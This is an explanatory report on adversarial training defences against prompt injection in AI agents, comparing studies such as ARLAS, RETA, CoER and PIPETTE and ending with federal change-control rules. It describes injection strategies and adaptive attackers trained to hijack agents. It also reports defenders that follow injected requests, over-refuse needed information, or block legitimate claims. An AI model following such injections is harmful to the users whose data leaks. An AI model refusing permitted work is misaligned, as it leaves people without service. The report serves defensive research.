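If each side trains only against the other's latest version, the two can cycle through the same attacks and defences. Suppose an attacker in the benefits office first succeeds with forged supervisor approvals. The assistant learns to reject them, so the attacker switches to fake error messages. While learning to ignore those, the assistant may forget how to handle forged approvals, and the attacker can use them again. ARLAS avoids this by keeping every earlier version of the attacker and drawing one at random for each of the agent's training runs. The attacker always trains against the latest agent, because it learns little from attacks that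 beat only older versions.

On web tasks held out of training, the strongest ARLAS attacker got a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to leak information in 55% of runs before training and 34% after the full training. The rate was 41% for an agent trained only against the latest attacker and 48% for one trained on web tasks with no attacker. When nobody attacked it, the fully trained agent completed 56% of tasks, up from 38% before training, but training on the tasks alone produced a similar gain.

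The improvement hardly carried over to AgentDojo, where both the tasks and the attacks were new to the agent. The attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% on the Gemma model and from 1.6% to 1.4% on a Qwen model. These rates left little room for improvement to begin with, but the results are still weak evidence that ARLAS would protect an agent doing a different job.

### RETA

Joint training takes a lot of compute, and part of its benefit may come simply from having better attacks to train on. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents RETA, which trains the attacker and defender in separate steps. The attacker first learns against a frozen model that has no defence, and RETA stores every attack that works. The defender then learns by reinforcement learning on the stored attacks, so the attacker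 never learns from the defender's responses.

An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked first. In a pilot, the researchers trained a defender on attacks from RL-Hammer, most of which followed two templates. Against one family of attacks outside the training data, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore adds a reward for new approaches. A language model describes the approach behind each attack, and another scores from 1 to 5 how fully a list of 32 known approaches explains it. The reward is

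1 − (score − 1)/4

An attack that the list explains completely earns nothing extra, and one that scores 2 earns 0.75. RETA rebuilds the list every 50 training steps, so an approach loses its novelty once the attacker has used it successfully.

Before each action, the defender must write a short check. In it, the defender identifies any attempt in the latest tool result to redirect it, and confirms that its next action follows from the user's request alone. The defender earns separate rewards for resisting the attack, completing the user's task and writing this check properly.

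He and colleagues tested the finished defence with six adaptive attacks, including RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith, which train a new attacker for each pairing tested. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attacks' average success rate was 2.9%, compared with 32.1% for the undefended model and 12.5% for Meta-SecAlign. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 3.75%, compared with 14.2% for the undefended model and 5.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

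These are among the lowest published rates against attackers trained on the finished defence, but each attack was tried on only 40 cases. The most successful, a search attack, hijacked the Qwen model in 3 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 20%. The same attack succeeded in 20 cases when the defender had trained only on prewritten attacks, and in 7 when it had trained on the stored attacks without the written check and separate rewards.

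In several of the remaining failures, the defender correctly described the injected request as untrusted and then carried it out anyway. In others, it refused to use information that the user's task required. A benefits office would probably see many failures of the second kind, because an assistant answering its messages has to act on the requests they contain.

### How CoER trains the two sides

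CoER, from South China University of Technology, returns to joint training and adds a final imitation stage. Attacker and defender both start as Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. They train against each other in simulations of seven settings, including banking, travel, office work and shopping.

The attacker can write text at fixed places in the results that the defender's tools return. A task may contain several such places, so an attacker whose first injection fails can revise the next one during the same run. The attacker sees the defender's visible messages and tool calls, its own earlier attempts and whether its goal has been met, but not the defender's private reasoning. With full feedback, one trained attacker succeeded against the untrained model in 38.8% of cases, compared with 29.6% without it.

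Attacks from the untrained attacker were often too weak to learn from. In the first stage, two stronger language models attacked the untrained defender, and Zhang and colleagues kept 3,995 conversations in which an attack succeeded. The attacker learned to imitate every turn in them, including attempts that failed before a later one succeeded.

The second stage trains both sides with PPO, each with its own critic. A quarter of the 12,705 training cases contain no attack. In the rest, the opponents vary:

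| Share of attacked runs | Attacker | Defender | Which side learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Latest version | Latest version | Both |
| 25% | Earlier version | Latest version | Defender |
| 25% | Latest version | Earlier version | Attacker |
| 10% | Prewritten text | Latest version | Defender |

The third row is an addition to the ARLAS design. Earlier defenders behave differently from the latest one, so the attacker faces a wider range of responses.

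Training raised the attacker's success rate against the untrained defender from 38.8% to 49.6% after imitation and 65.7% after joint training, counting only runs that reached a point where the attacker could inject text. Joint training can look like it is failing because the attacker improves along with the defender. Between the first and last quarters of the training log, attacks became more successful and the defender's average reward fell from 0.30 to 0.19, but later tests against a fixed attacker confirmed that the defender had improved.

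In the third stage, refinement, the attackers retained from joint training attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Programs check whether each run completed the user's task and whether the attack failed. The defender then learns to imitate the runs that pass both checks. The final set contains 4,907 attacked runs and 853 in which no injection appeared. Successful runs give the defender worked examples of how to finish a task under attack, which the reward can't provide.

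### The defender's reward

During joint training, CoER's defender receives one reward at the end of each run:

- 1 if it completes the task and the attack fails
- −0.2 if it fails the task but the attack also fails
- −1 if the attack succeeds, whether or not it completes the task

Let u be the share of runs that end in safe completion and a the share that end in compromise. The remaining 1 − u − a are safe failures, so the average reward is

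u − a − 0.2(1 − u − a) = 1.2u − 0.8a − 0.2

A defender that always refuses has u = 0 and a = 0 and gets a reward of −0.2. If it instead attempts the task, is compromised with probability p, and otherwise succeeds, its expected reward is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. This is better than −0.2 as long as p is below 0.6.

The reward therefore favours going ahead even at a 59% risk of compromise. If the defender completes only half of its uncompromised runs, the limit falls to about 43%. These figures describe what the reward encourages when the model can't tell the injection from the task. The trained model need not take such risks often, since it can usually ignore the injection and do the task.

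A benefits office would hardly accept those odds for claimants' addresses. If f is the penalty for a safe failure and c the penalty for a compromise, attempting the task is better when

p < (1 + f)/(1 + c)

With f still at 0.2, a compromise penalty of 20 lowers the limit to 5.7%, and a penalty of 100 to 1.2%. An office might also vary the penalty with the harm, since exposing a medical record is worse than adding an advertisement to a reply. For an urgent payment, it might raise f, because doing nothing could leave a claimant without money for food.

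However, a very large penalty could ruin the training. The untrained model was compromised in about 41% of attacked test cases, so with a penalty of 100 it would probably learn to stop attempting tasks before it learned to recognise attacks. A designer could start with CoER's values and raise the penalty as the defender improves.

CoER's reward also has no separate value for asking a person. The defender's instructions are to complete every task without requesting confirmation, and a run that stopped to ask would earn the same −0.2 as one that gave up. An agency that wants its assistant to refer doubtful cases to a person would need to add that option to both the instructions and the reward.

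*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender 1 or −1 for safety and another 1 or −1 for meeting the user's legitimate requirements.

| Outcome | ARLAS | CoER | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed, attack fails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Task not completed, attack fails | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Task completed, attack succeeds | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Task not completed, attack succeeds | −1 | −1 | −2 |

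Suppose the benefits assistant answers the question about the late payment but also discloses the other claimant's address. AgentSafeEvo gives this run the same score as one that neither answers the question nor discloses anything. ARLAS penalises a leak no more than a failed task, so the agent never gains by refusing. Of the three, only CoER gives every compromised run a lower reward than every run that fails safely.

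AgentSafeEvo also lets its attacker write the user's request and the tool descriptions, as well as plant text in tool results, so it can practise direct injection, misinformation and harmful requests too. This freedom creates a new problem, because the attacker's reward is highest on tasks where the defender always does badly, but GRPO cannot learn from a group of identical scores. The system therefore gives more weight to tasks with mixed results. For example, if four runs of one task all score −2 and four runs of another score 2, 2, −2 and −2, the second task counts for more in training both models.

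### Results on Qwen3.5-9B

The main test of CoER covered 1,187 cases with an adaptive attacker. Zhang and colleagues repeated it with three random seeds. Safe completion means that the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed.

| Defender | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate | Safe completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.92% | 41.31% | 39.60% |
| Reinforcement learning against prewritten attacks | 75.58% | 31.03% | 46.70% |
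| Joint training, latest opponents only | 80.04% | 28.14% | 52.93% |
| Joint training with past opponents | 79.19% | 25.78% | 54.84% |
| The same defender after refinement | 80.47% | 0.22% | 76.24% |

The final rate of 0.22% is 8 successful attacks in 3,561 runs. The final defender came from one training run, so the three seeds measure how much the result varies when the same model repeats the test, but not how much it would vary after retraining.

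Joint training accounts for 15.5 points of the 41-point fall in attack success. About 10 of those points came from practice against prewritten attacks alone, without an attacker that learns. Training the attacker as well lowered the rate by another 3 points, and adding past opponents lowered it by a little over 2 more.

A separate comparison of past opponents found similarly small effects. The defender safely completed 614 of the 1,187 cases without past opponents, 619 with past attackers only (as in ARLAS), 625 with past defenders only, and 642 with both. Each version had a single training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

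### How much did reinforcement learning contribute?

The biggest drop in the table came from refinement, which is ordinary supervised learning. The reinforcement learning may therefore have been nearly unnecessary, since the defender might have learned just as much by imitating GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek from the start. Zhang and colleagues tested this by refining four versions of the defender, two starting from the untrained model and two from the jointly trained one. In each pair, one version learned from teachers facing prewritten attacks and the other from teachers facing the trained attackers. All four used the same source cases, teachers and amount of training.

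| Starting model | Attacks the teachers faced | Attack success rate | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Prewritten | 15.00% | 58.97% |
| Untrained | From trained attackers | 5.98% | 66.98% |
| Jointly trained | Prewritten | 9.01% | 65.04% |
| Jointly trained | From trained attackers | 0.25% | 75.40% |

The first row uses none of CoER's reinforcement learning, yet its 15% is well below the 26% that joint training reached alone. On this test, imitating good teachers worked better than joint training.

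But refinement worked much better after joint training. Starting from the jointly trained model lowered attack success by about 6 points with either set of examples, and using the trained attackers to collect the examples lowered it by about 9 points from either starting model. The trained attackers were apparently more useful as a source of examples than as opponents in training. As opponents, they had improved on prewritten attacks by only about 5 points, even with past opponents included.

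Together, the two changes account for nearly 15 points, close to the 15.5 that joint training achieved before refinement. By either measure, reinforcement learning accounted for a little over a third of the total fall. Its practical value is greater than that share suggests, because imitation alone left 178 of 1,187 attacks successful (about one in seven), while the full method left 3 (about one in 400). An office that needed the lower rate would have needed reinforcement learning, at least against this attacker. Zhang and colleagues evaluated each of these four versions once.

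### The attacker in the test

The same trained attacker faced every defender in the main test. It could adapt by changing its next injection after seeing what the defender did, but its weights stayed fixed, so it could not learn over many runs what worked against a particular defence.

Testing every defender against the same attacker makes the comparison fairer, but it still favours the refined defender. The attacker had trained against earlier versions of the defender but never against the refined one. The refined defender had trained on thousands of examples of other models resisting attackers from the same joint training, so the attacker's style was familiar to it even though the tasks were new.

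Models with no CoER training also did well against the attacker. Of its attacks, 10 of 1,187 succeeded against GPT-5.4, and 5 of 1,186 against GLM-5.2, one of the two teachers. But the attacker was trained against Qwen3.5, and its methods may not transfer well to other models, so these low rates are poor evidence that either model would resist an attacker trained against it.

### Further attacks on the finished defender

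Zhang and colleagues also gave the attackers more chances. Four attackers kept from joint training each made two attempts at every case, and they counted an attack as successful if any of the eight attempts worked.

| Attempts allowed | Cases compromised, of 1,187 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 15 | 1.26% |
| 4 | 37 | 3.12% |
| 8 | 59 | 4.97% |

If every attempt had an independent 0.25% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed in about 2% of cases. The actual rate was two and a half times that, so the first-attempt result overstated the defence's strength. Against the model refined without any reinforcement learning, the same eight attempts succeeded in 23% of cases, so CoER still had a large advantage. However, these attackers also helped produce the refinement data, so the defender had already trained on examples of resisting them.

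In another test, the researchers froze the final defender, took an attacker from partway through joint training, and continued its reinforcement learning against that defender alone. The attacker's success rate began at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% with seven successes, and then fell.

This is the closest Zhang and colleagues came to attacking the finished defence with an opponent trained for the purpose, but they did not train a new attacker against it. The attacker they used had learned its strategies against earlier defenders, and refinement had taught the defender to resist those strategies. At a success rate of 0.36%, the attacker also received a full reward only about once in 280 attempts. RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith all include techniques for learning when successes are that rare, but Zhang and colleagues tried none of them on CoER. The attacker may therefore have failed partly because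 rewards were so rare, and not only because the defence was strong.

He and colleagues ran all three of those attacks against RETA. RETA's 40 cases are arguably better evidence than CoER's 1,187 on whether a determined attacker can learn to beat the finished model, which is the question that matters most to an agency.

### Results on outside benchmarks

AgentLAB supplies an attacker that played no part in CoER's training. GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could rewrite each failed attack once. The test used 949 cases whose attack goals were absent from the defender's training, although some of the simulated tools had also appeared in its training.

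| Defender | Attack success rate | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| After joint training | 15.8% | 70.4% |
| After refinement | 14.1% | 77.1% |

This nearly reverses the earlier result. Joint training accounts for more than 90% of the fall in attack success, and refinement for less than 2 percentage points. Attacks succeeded against the refined model in about one case in seven, roughly 60 times the rate in the main test.

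The two tests differ in their tasks and goals as well as their attackers, so the gap could have more than one cause. A likely one is that refinement trained the defender against the particular attacks its teachers had faced, whereas joint training gave it a more general defence. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker built on the same model as the defender may miss weaknesses that a different one would find. For a government office, whose attackers could use any model, 14% is probably a better guide than 0.22%.

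Refinement mattered more against the static attacks in InjecAgent. With a stronger form of injection, the attack success rate fell from 22.7% before training to 17.4% after joint training and 2.0% after refinement. With the basic form, the refined model resisted all 1,043 attacks.

A further test used one standard prewritten attack across CoER's seven settings. Without an attack, the refined and untrained models both completed 80.9% of tasks overall, because gains in shopping and software projects offset losses elsewhere. In banking, the number of tasks completed fell from 15 of 16 to 11, though 16 tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion. In travel, refinement left attack success unchanged at 2.9% but reduced safe completion from 82% to 67%. Because an overall average can hide such losses, an agency would need to test the model on the tasks its own staff do.

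Long tasks remain difficult. In the main test, the refined model safely completed 84% of cases that needed three or fewer tool calls, but only 54% of those that needed eight or more. Almost all the failures in the longer group were unfinished tasks, not hijackings. Handling a caseworker's morning messages would be a task of this length, and many of the messages would be left unhandled.

Few agencies could run this training themselves. CoER's joint stage used 56 processors of the kind AI companies rent out by the hour, and the researchers do not give its total cost. The method also needs access to the model's weights, along with simulated tasks and programs that check whether each task ended safely. For a benefits office, somebody would first have to write those programs and decide what counts as a proper disclosure for each kind of request.

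## PIPETTE: variety of attacks against number of attacks

CoER's trained attackers helped the defender more as a source of examples than as opponents. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attacker that succeeds most often is the best source of such examples, and found that the more successful attacker usually produced the weaker defence.

### Two collections of attacks

The opening experiment compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, both of which had already broken published defences. It had three stages:

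1. Each attacker trained for 250 steps against an undefended model on 560 practice tasks, such as shopping and software projects. The researchers kept every injection that worked.
2. They trained the undefended model on each collection in two ways. Under imitation, it learned to act on the attacked task as it had on a clean copy. Under reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for completing the user's task without carrying out the injection.
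3. They tested the results on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks absent from the training. One was a static attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two, TAP and Genetic, are adaptive searches in which a language model rewrites an injection up to about 250 times, guided by what the agent did.

Against Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282. However, after the model was trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's collection, the most successful of the three test attacks hijacked it in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's collection.

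| Model and training | Hijacked, RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked, PISmith's attacks | Clean utility, RL-Hammer's attacks | Clean utility, PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 49.5% | 53.6% |

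PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but in two of those three the gap was only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 could be due to chance, since independent samples of 40 would differ by that much about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good. On Qwen3-4B, the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks also completed fewer ordinary tasks, and an agent that does less of what its user asks may also follow fewer of an attacker's instructions. The safest conclusion is that PISmith's larger collection brought no clear benefit.

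He and colleagues deliberately chose 40 hard tasks, in each of which static attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often an attack would succeed across AgentDojo as a whole.

### Mode collapse

The researchers attribute the result partly to *mode collapse*, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning settles on a narrow set of outputs that reliably earn reward.

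Suppose a school pays a question-writer for every arithmetic question its pupils get wrong. The writer discovers that the pupils forget to carry when they add, and writes a thousand addition questions about trains, apples and bus fares. The pupils practise on all thousand and learn to carry, but they still can't do fractions. A program that compares wording would rate the thousand questions as varied, because a question about trains shares few words with one about apples. It would also rate an addition question about apples as similar to a fractions question about apples, although the two test different skills.

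In prompt injection, the equivalent of a skill is a strategy for overriding the user's request, such as claiming that the agent has already finished it. An attacker rewarded only for success gains little by finding a second strategy while the first still works. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but their methods respond to the text of an attack. RL-Hammer reports that its attacker could earn a variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

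*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that text similarity is a poor guide to the strategy behind a jailbreak. In one comparison, prompts with the same goal but different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65 out of a maximum of 1, while prompts with the same strategy but different goals averaged 0.35.

Text measures still have some use. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that earned extra reward when its text differed from a set of reference attacks. With this reward, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar kinds of case and more often on unfamiliar ones, but training collapsed under some settings.

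Two studies at Microsoft used jailbreaks to study how the narrowing develops. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together in three separate runs. By the end, the average difference between attacks written for the same request had fallen to 61–63% of its starting level, while the typical success rate during training had risen from about 4% to 40%.

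A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared training against a frozen defender with training against one that was also learning. Halfway through training, the attacker retained 50% of its original variety against the frozen defender and 89% against the learning one. Joint training of the kind CoER uses may therefore delay the loss of variety, but it did not prevent it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so a reward for success kept favouring attacks similar to those that had already worked. Tava ran each condition only once and measured differences in text, so the study does not show directly how many strategies the attacker lost.

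Another option is to change the attacker's objective. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), the attacker learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If three attacks earn rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, this attacker would use them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time, whereas one that maximises its average reward would use only the first.

### A reward for strategies not yet covered

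PIPETTE keeps the reward for success and adds another for *strategy coverage*, which means using strategies that the collection does not yet contain. The idea comes from Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, who found that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of techniques. He and colleagues had already used an early form of the reward in RETA. In PIPETTE it works as follows:

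1. The attacker writes six injections for each of 12 practice tasks, and the training program tries each one on a frozen, undefended model.
2. For every injection that works, a small language model describes the strategies in it and how each one redirects the agent. It leaves out details such as names and account numbers.
3. Another model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar meanings.
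4. *Dictionary learning* finds 32 reference vectors that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate all the descriptions. A language model then gives each reference vector a name and a definition.
5. When a new attack arrives, the program finds the dictionary entries that best reconstruct its description. A larger language model grades how fully those entries explain the attack, and the program converts the grade to a score E between 0 and 1.

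The fourth step minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X contains the descriptions, D is the dictionary and Γ is the set of weights that combine its entries. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Without that penalty, each description could be a blend of all 32 entries, and the entries would be less likely to correspond to recognisable strategies.

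The coverage reward is

r = s(1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. Suppose the attacker writes three injections for a task like answering the late-payment email, and the dictionary already contains the claim that the task is finished:

| Injection | s | E | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same claim in new words, and works | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Presents the attacker's request as an item on the office's to-do list, and works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
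| Tries another strategy missing from the dictionary, and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third injection earns nothing, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing unusual text that has no effect.

The first injection still earns the ordinary reward for success. PIPETTE standardises each reward within the group, then gives success a weight of 1 and coverage a weight of 0.5. A reward for correct format makes no difference here if all three injections earn it. Before a final rescaling, the combined advantages are about +0.35 for the repeated strategy, +1.41 for the new one and −1.77 for the third injection. Training therefore favours the new strategy about four times as strongly as the repeated one, but does not discourage the repeat.

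The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps. Descriptions from earlier rounds stay in the data, so the attacker cannot earn the bonus again by returning to an old strategy. New descriptions enter only if their attacks had E below 0.5, because thousands of near-copies could otherwise dominate the dictionary.

To check the older attackers for mode collapse, the researchers built dictionaries from the attacks each had collected by successive points in training, then graded how well each dictionary explained the static test attack. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first 50 steps. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60. The researchers have not compared the grader's scores with human judgments. PIPETTE's attacker also trained on scores of this kind, so some of its apparent variety could reflect quirks of the grader.

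The effect on the trained models is better evidence. PIPETTE's attacker succeeded on 70.54% of Qwen3-4B's practice tasks and collected 8,299 injections, only slightly more than PISmith. But after Qwen3-4B was trained on PIPETTE's collection with reinforcement learning, the most successful test attack hijacked it in 8 of 40 tasks, compared with 19 for PISmith's collection and 11 for RL-Hammer's. PIPETTE's collection also gave the lowest figure in the other three setups, with 1 task for Qwen3-4B trained by imitation, 4 for Llama trained by reinforcement learning and 2 for Llama trained by imitation.

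Strategy coverage may not explain all of this improvement. At each step, PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 practice tasks, while the other two attackers worked on four each. Over 250 steps, it worked on each task about five times on average, compared with fewer than two for the others. Its collection of attacks may therefore have contained a better mix of tasks as well as strategies. A fairer test would run PIPETTE's attacker on the same task schedule with and without the coverage reward.

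### Credit for individual tokens

A second weakness of the ordinary reward is that an agent doesn't learn which part of its output caused a failure. It scores zero whether it carries out the injection or ignores the injection but abandons the user's task.

PIPETTE's defender starts with a written check like RETA's, looking for attempts to redirect it and confirming that its next action serves the user's request. It then trains by reinforcement learning on the collected attacks, with clean tasks making up a quarter of the mix. PIPETTE also assigns credit to individual tokens to direct the training more precisely.

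The method relies on something that developers know in training but an agent does not know in use, which is exactly what the injection says. After the agent produces its output, the training program has the same model score every token twice. For one score, the model has a note telling it to ignore the injection, and for the other, a note telling it to obey. The credit is

c = log(p_ignore / p_obey)

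where the two terms are the token's probabilities after each note. Suppose the benefits assistant begins a search for the other claimant's record. If the token that starts this search has a probability of 0.02 after the first note and 0.5 after the second, c is −3.2. A token that starts the reply about the late payment might have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, which gives +1.8. Both notes quote the injection in the same format, so most of the effect of simply adding a note should cancel out.

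Each token's final advantage is

A_token = A + 0.1 × clip(c − b, −2, 2)

where A is the advantage for the whole run and b is the average credit in the batch. If b is zero, the search token loses 0.2 and the reply token gains 0.18. These changes are small when A is around 1. They matter more when every run of a task earns the same reward, because A is then zero.

The researchers added the components one at a time on Qwen3-4B, using the static attack that imitates chat formatting:

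| Training | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Ordinary reward | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the written check | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the written check and token credit | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

Most of the protection came from training with the ordinary reward on PIPETTE's collection of attacks. The written check mainly helped the agent complete its task under attack, and token credit mainly helped when there was no attack. The final agent completed 63 of 97 tasks without attacks (a clean utility of 64.95%), three more than the original model. This small difference could be chance, but it suggests that the training did not make the agent too cautious to work.

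### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

The researchers tested the complete method on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another set of simulated agent tasks. Averaged over five static attacks on each benchmark, the attack success rate for Qwen3-4B was 0.48% on AgentDojo and 0.70% on ASB. For Llama it was 0.43% and 0.50%. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, had the highest rates after training, at 2.24% and 1.75%, down from 47.29% and 22.30%.

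The adaptive searches covered three models on the 40 hard tasks, but not Qwen3-4B with the complete method. This table shows how many tasks each search succeeded on. The comparison defence for Llama was Meta-SecAlign, and for Qwen3.6 it was SecOPD, another training method.

| Model | Search | No added defence | Comparison defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAP | 3 | 1 | 0 |
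| Llama 3.1 8B | Genetic | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | TAP | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Genetic | 28 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | TAP | 20 | – | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Genetic | 37 | – | 4 |

PIPETTE's rates ranged from 0% to 10%, and it did better than the comparison defence in every test that had one. Static attacks would have hidden much of this difference, because on Llama both Meta-SecAlign and PIPETTE kept the average rate for static attacks on AgentDojo below 1%.

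The adaptive attackers were much weaker than some in other studies. Genetic is the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used, but here a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the injections instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 248 queries instead of 800. A stronger attacker would probably get past PIPETTE more often.

Neither search had instructions designed for PIPETTE. Unlike in the tests of RETA, the researchers did not train a new attacker against the finished defence.

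### PromptGuard and the cost of discarding data

The detector PromptGuard stopped few attacks in the study of 12 defences, but it was very effective against the static attack that imitates chat formatting. On Qwen3-4B, this attack succeeded in 1 of 420 cases (0.24%) with PromptGuard and 6 (1.43%) with PIPETTE. However, the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks during the attack with PromptGuard, compared with 58.10% with PIPETTE and 31.90% with no defence.

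PromptGuard's utility was low because the system discards the whole tool result when the detector flags it. In the benefits office, that would remove the claimant's question about the late payment along with the hidden paragraph, leaving the assistant with nothing to answer. An attacker could exploit this by adding an obvious injection to shared documents so that the assistant loses access to them.

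A test without attacks would not reveal the problem, because PromptGuard's clean utility was 63.92%, slightly above the undefended model's. PromptGuard also offered much less protection against some other attacks, one of which succeeded in 31.19% of cases. An agency that compared only attack success rates under the first attack would have chosen PromptGuard over PIPETTE, even though PromptGuard left most of the work undone.

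PIPETTE needs no separate detector in use. On Qwen3-4B, it changed the average time for a clean task by between −0.47 and +0.62 seconds, depending on the type of work. As with other training defences, however, an agency cannot add it to a model it rents.

### Small tests and a single round of training

The adaptive tests have 40 tasks, so each task changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The four successes against GPT-OSS are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 24% on tasks like these, and the zero successes against Llama are consistent with a rate of up to about 9%.

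The practice tasks are also similar to AgentDojo's, since they come from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo. No task appears in both benchmarks, but they share tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some of their injections have similar aims, such as sending money to the attacker. A benefits office's records system could differ much more from the practice tasks than AgentDojo does.

The protected models had between 4 and 27 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at separating an injection from a task, but they may also be better at carrying out a complicated injection. The Genetic search hijacked the undefended 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in four times as many tasks as it did the 8-billion-parameter Llama, although the two models differ in more than size.

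Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered. This number is more informative than the number of successful attacks, but vendors can count techniques in different ways. PIPETTE's designers set the size of its dictionary at 32 entries in advance, so that figure does not measure how many strategies exist. A buyer would also need to know how the vendor decides that two attacks are different.

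PIPETTE makes one training pass. The attacker trains against the original model, and the defender then trains on the results. This can miss weaknesses that appear only in the trained defender. A second pass might find them, but He and colleagues expect that a new attacker could struggle to get enough early successes to learn from. All training takes place before deployment, so the agent cannot learn from a strategy that an attacker finds later.

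## Government rules for a defence that keeps learning

A defence that kept training after deployment could learn from a new attack within a day, but it would no longer be the system that officials had tested and approved. US federal agencies already have rules for systems that change after approval, though these rules were written mostly with ordinary software in mind.

Before a federal agency puts a computer system into service, a senior official reviews its safeguards, test results and remaining weaknesses. If the official accepts the remaining risk, they sign an *authorisation to operate*. That decision is based on the system as it was assessed, so later changes matter. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies commercial cloud services for federal use, follows the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in defining a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect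 the security or privacy posture of a system".

These rules don't bind the county benefits office, so the example here is a hypothetical federal agency that pays disability benefits.

### An overnight update

The agency has a gateway agent in front of the assistant that processes incoming claims. Each night the agent trains on the cases staff reviewed that day, then replaces its own weights. On Tuesday the reviewers confirm several prompt injections that tried to cancel the assistant's earlier instructions. By Wednesday morning the agent is blocking every claim in which someone asks the agency to disregard an earlier form. About 300 people a day write this, nearly all to correct a mistake.

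NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has a family for such changes. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces these controls and lists which ones each class of cloud service needs. Class D needs the most of the classes below, and class B needs the fewest.

| Requirement | Control | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse security and privacy effects before a change | CM-4 | B, C, D |
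| Restrict access for making changes | CM-5 | B, C, D |
| Review, approve and record controlled changes | CM-3 | C, D |
| Test and document a change before completing it | CM-3(2) | C, D |
| Verify afterwards that affected safeguards still work | CM-4(2) | C, D |
| Keep earlier versions to allow a return to them | CM-2(3) | C, D |
| Use software to prevent changes until someone approves them | CM-3(1) | D |
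| Analyse changes in a separate test environment | CM-4(1) | D |

Each organisation decides much of the detail itself, including how many earlier versions to keep and how long to keep records. For example, the U.S. Department of Education sets its own values in its *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025).

CM-3 also leaves the agency to decide which types of change need approval. NIST's discussion of the control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* reproduces, covers upgrades, modifications and unscheduled changes. New weights are a modification on any ordinary reading. Here they changed which claims the agency accepts. The agency would therefore have a weak case for treating them as only the output of a nightly training procedure it had already approved, like database contents that change without anyone's approval.

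If the agency does treat weights as controlled, Tuesday's update needed four things that it did not get.

Staff should be able to reconstruct what the agent did on a given day and why. CM-3 requires records of each change and the decision to make it. For a neural network, useful records would include the weights before and after the change, the training examples with their sources and labels, the thresholds and the test results.

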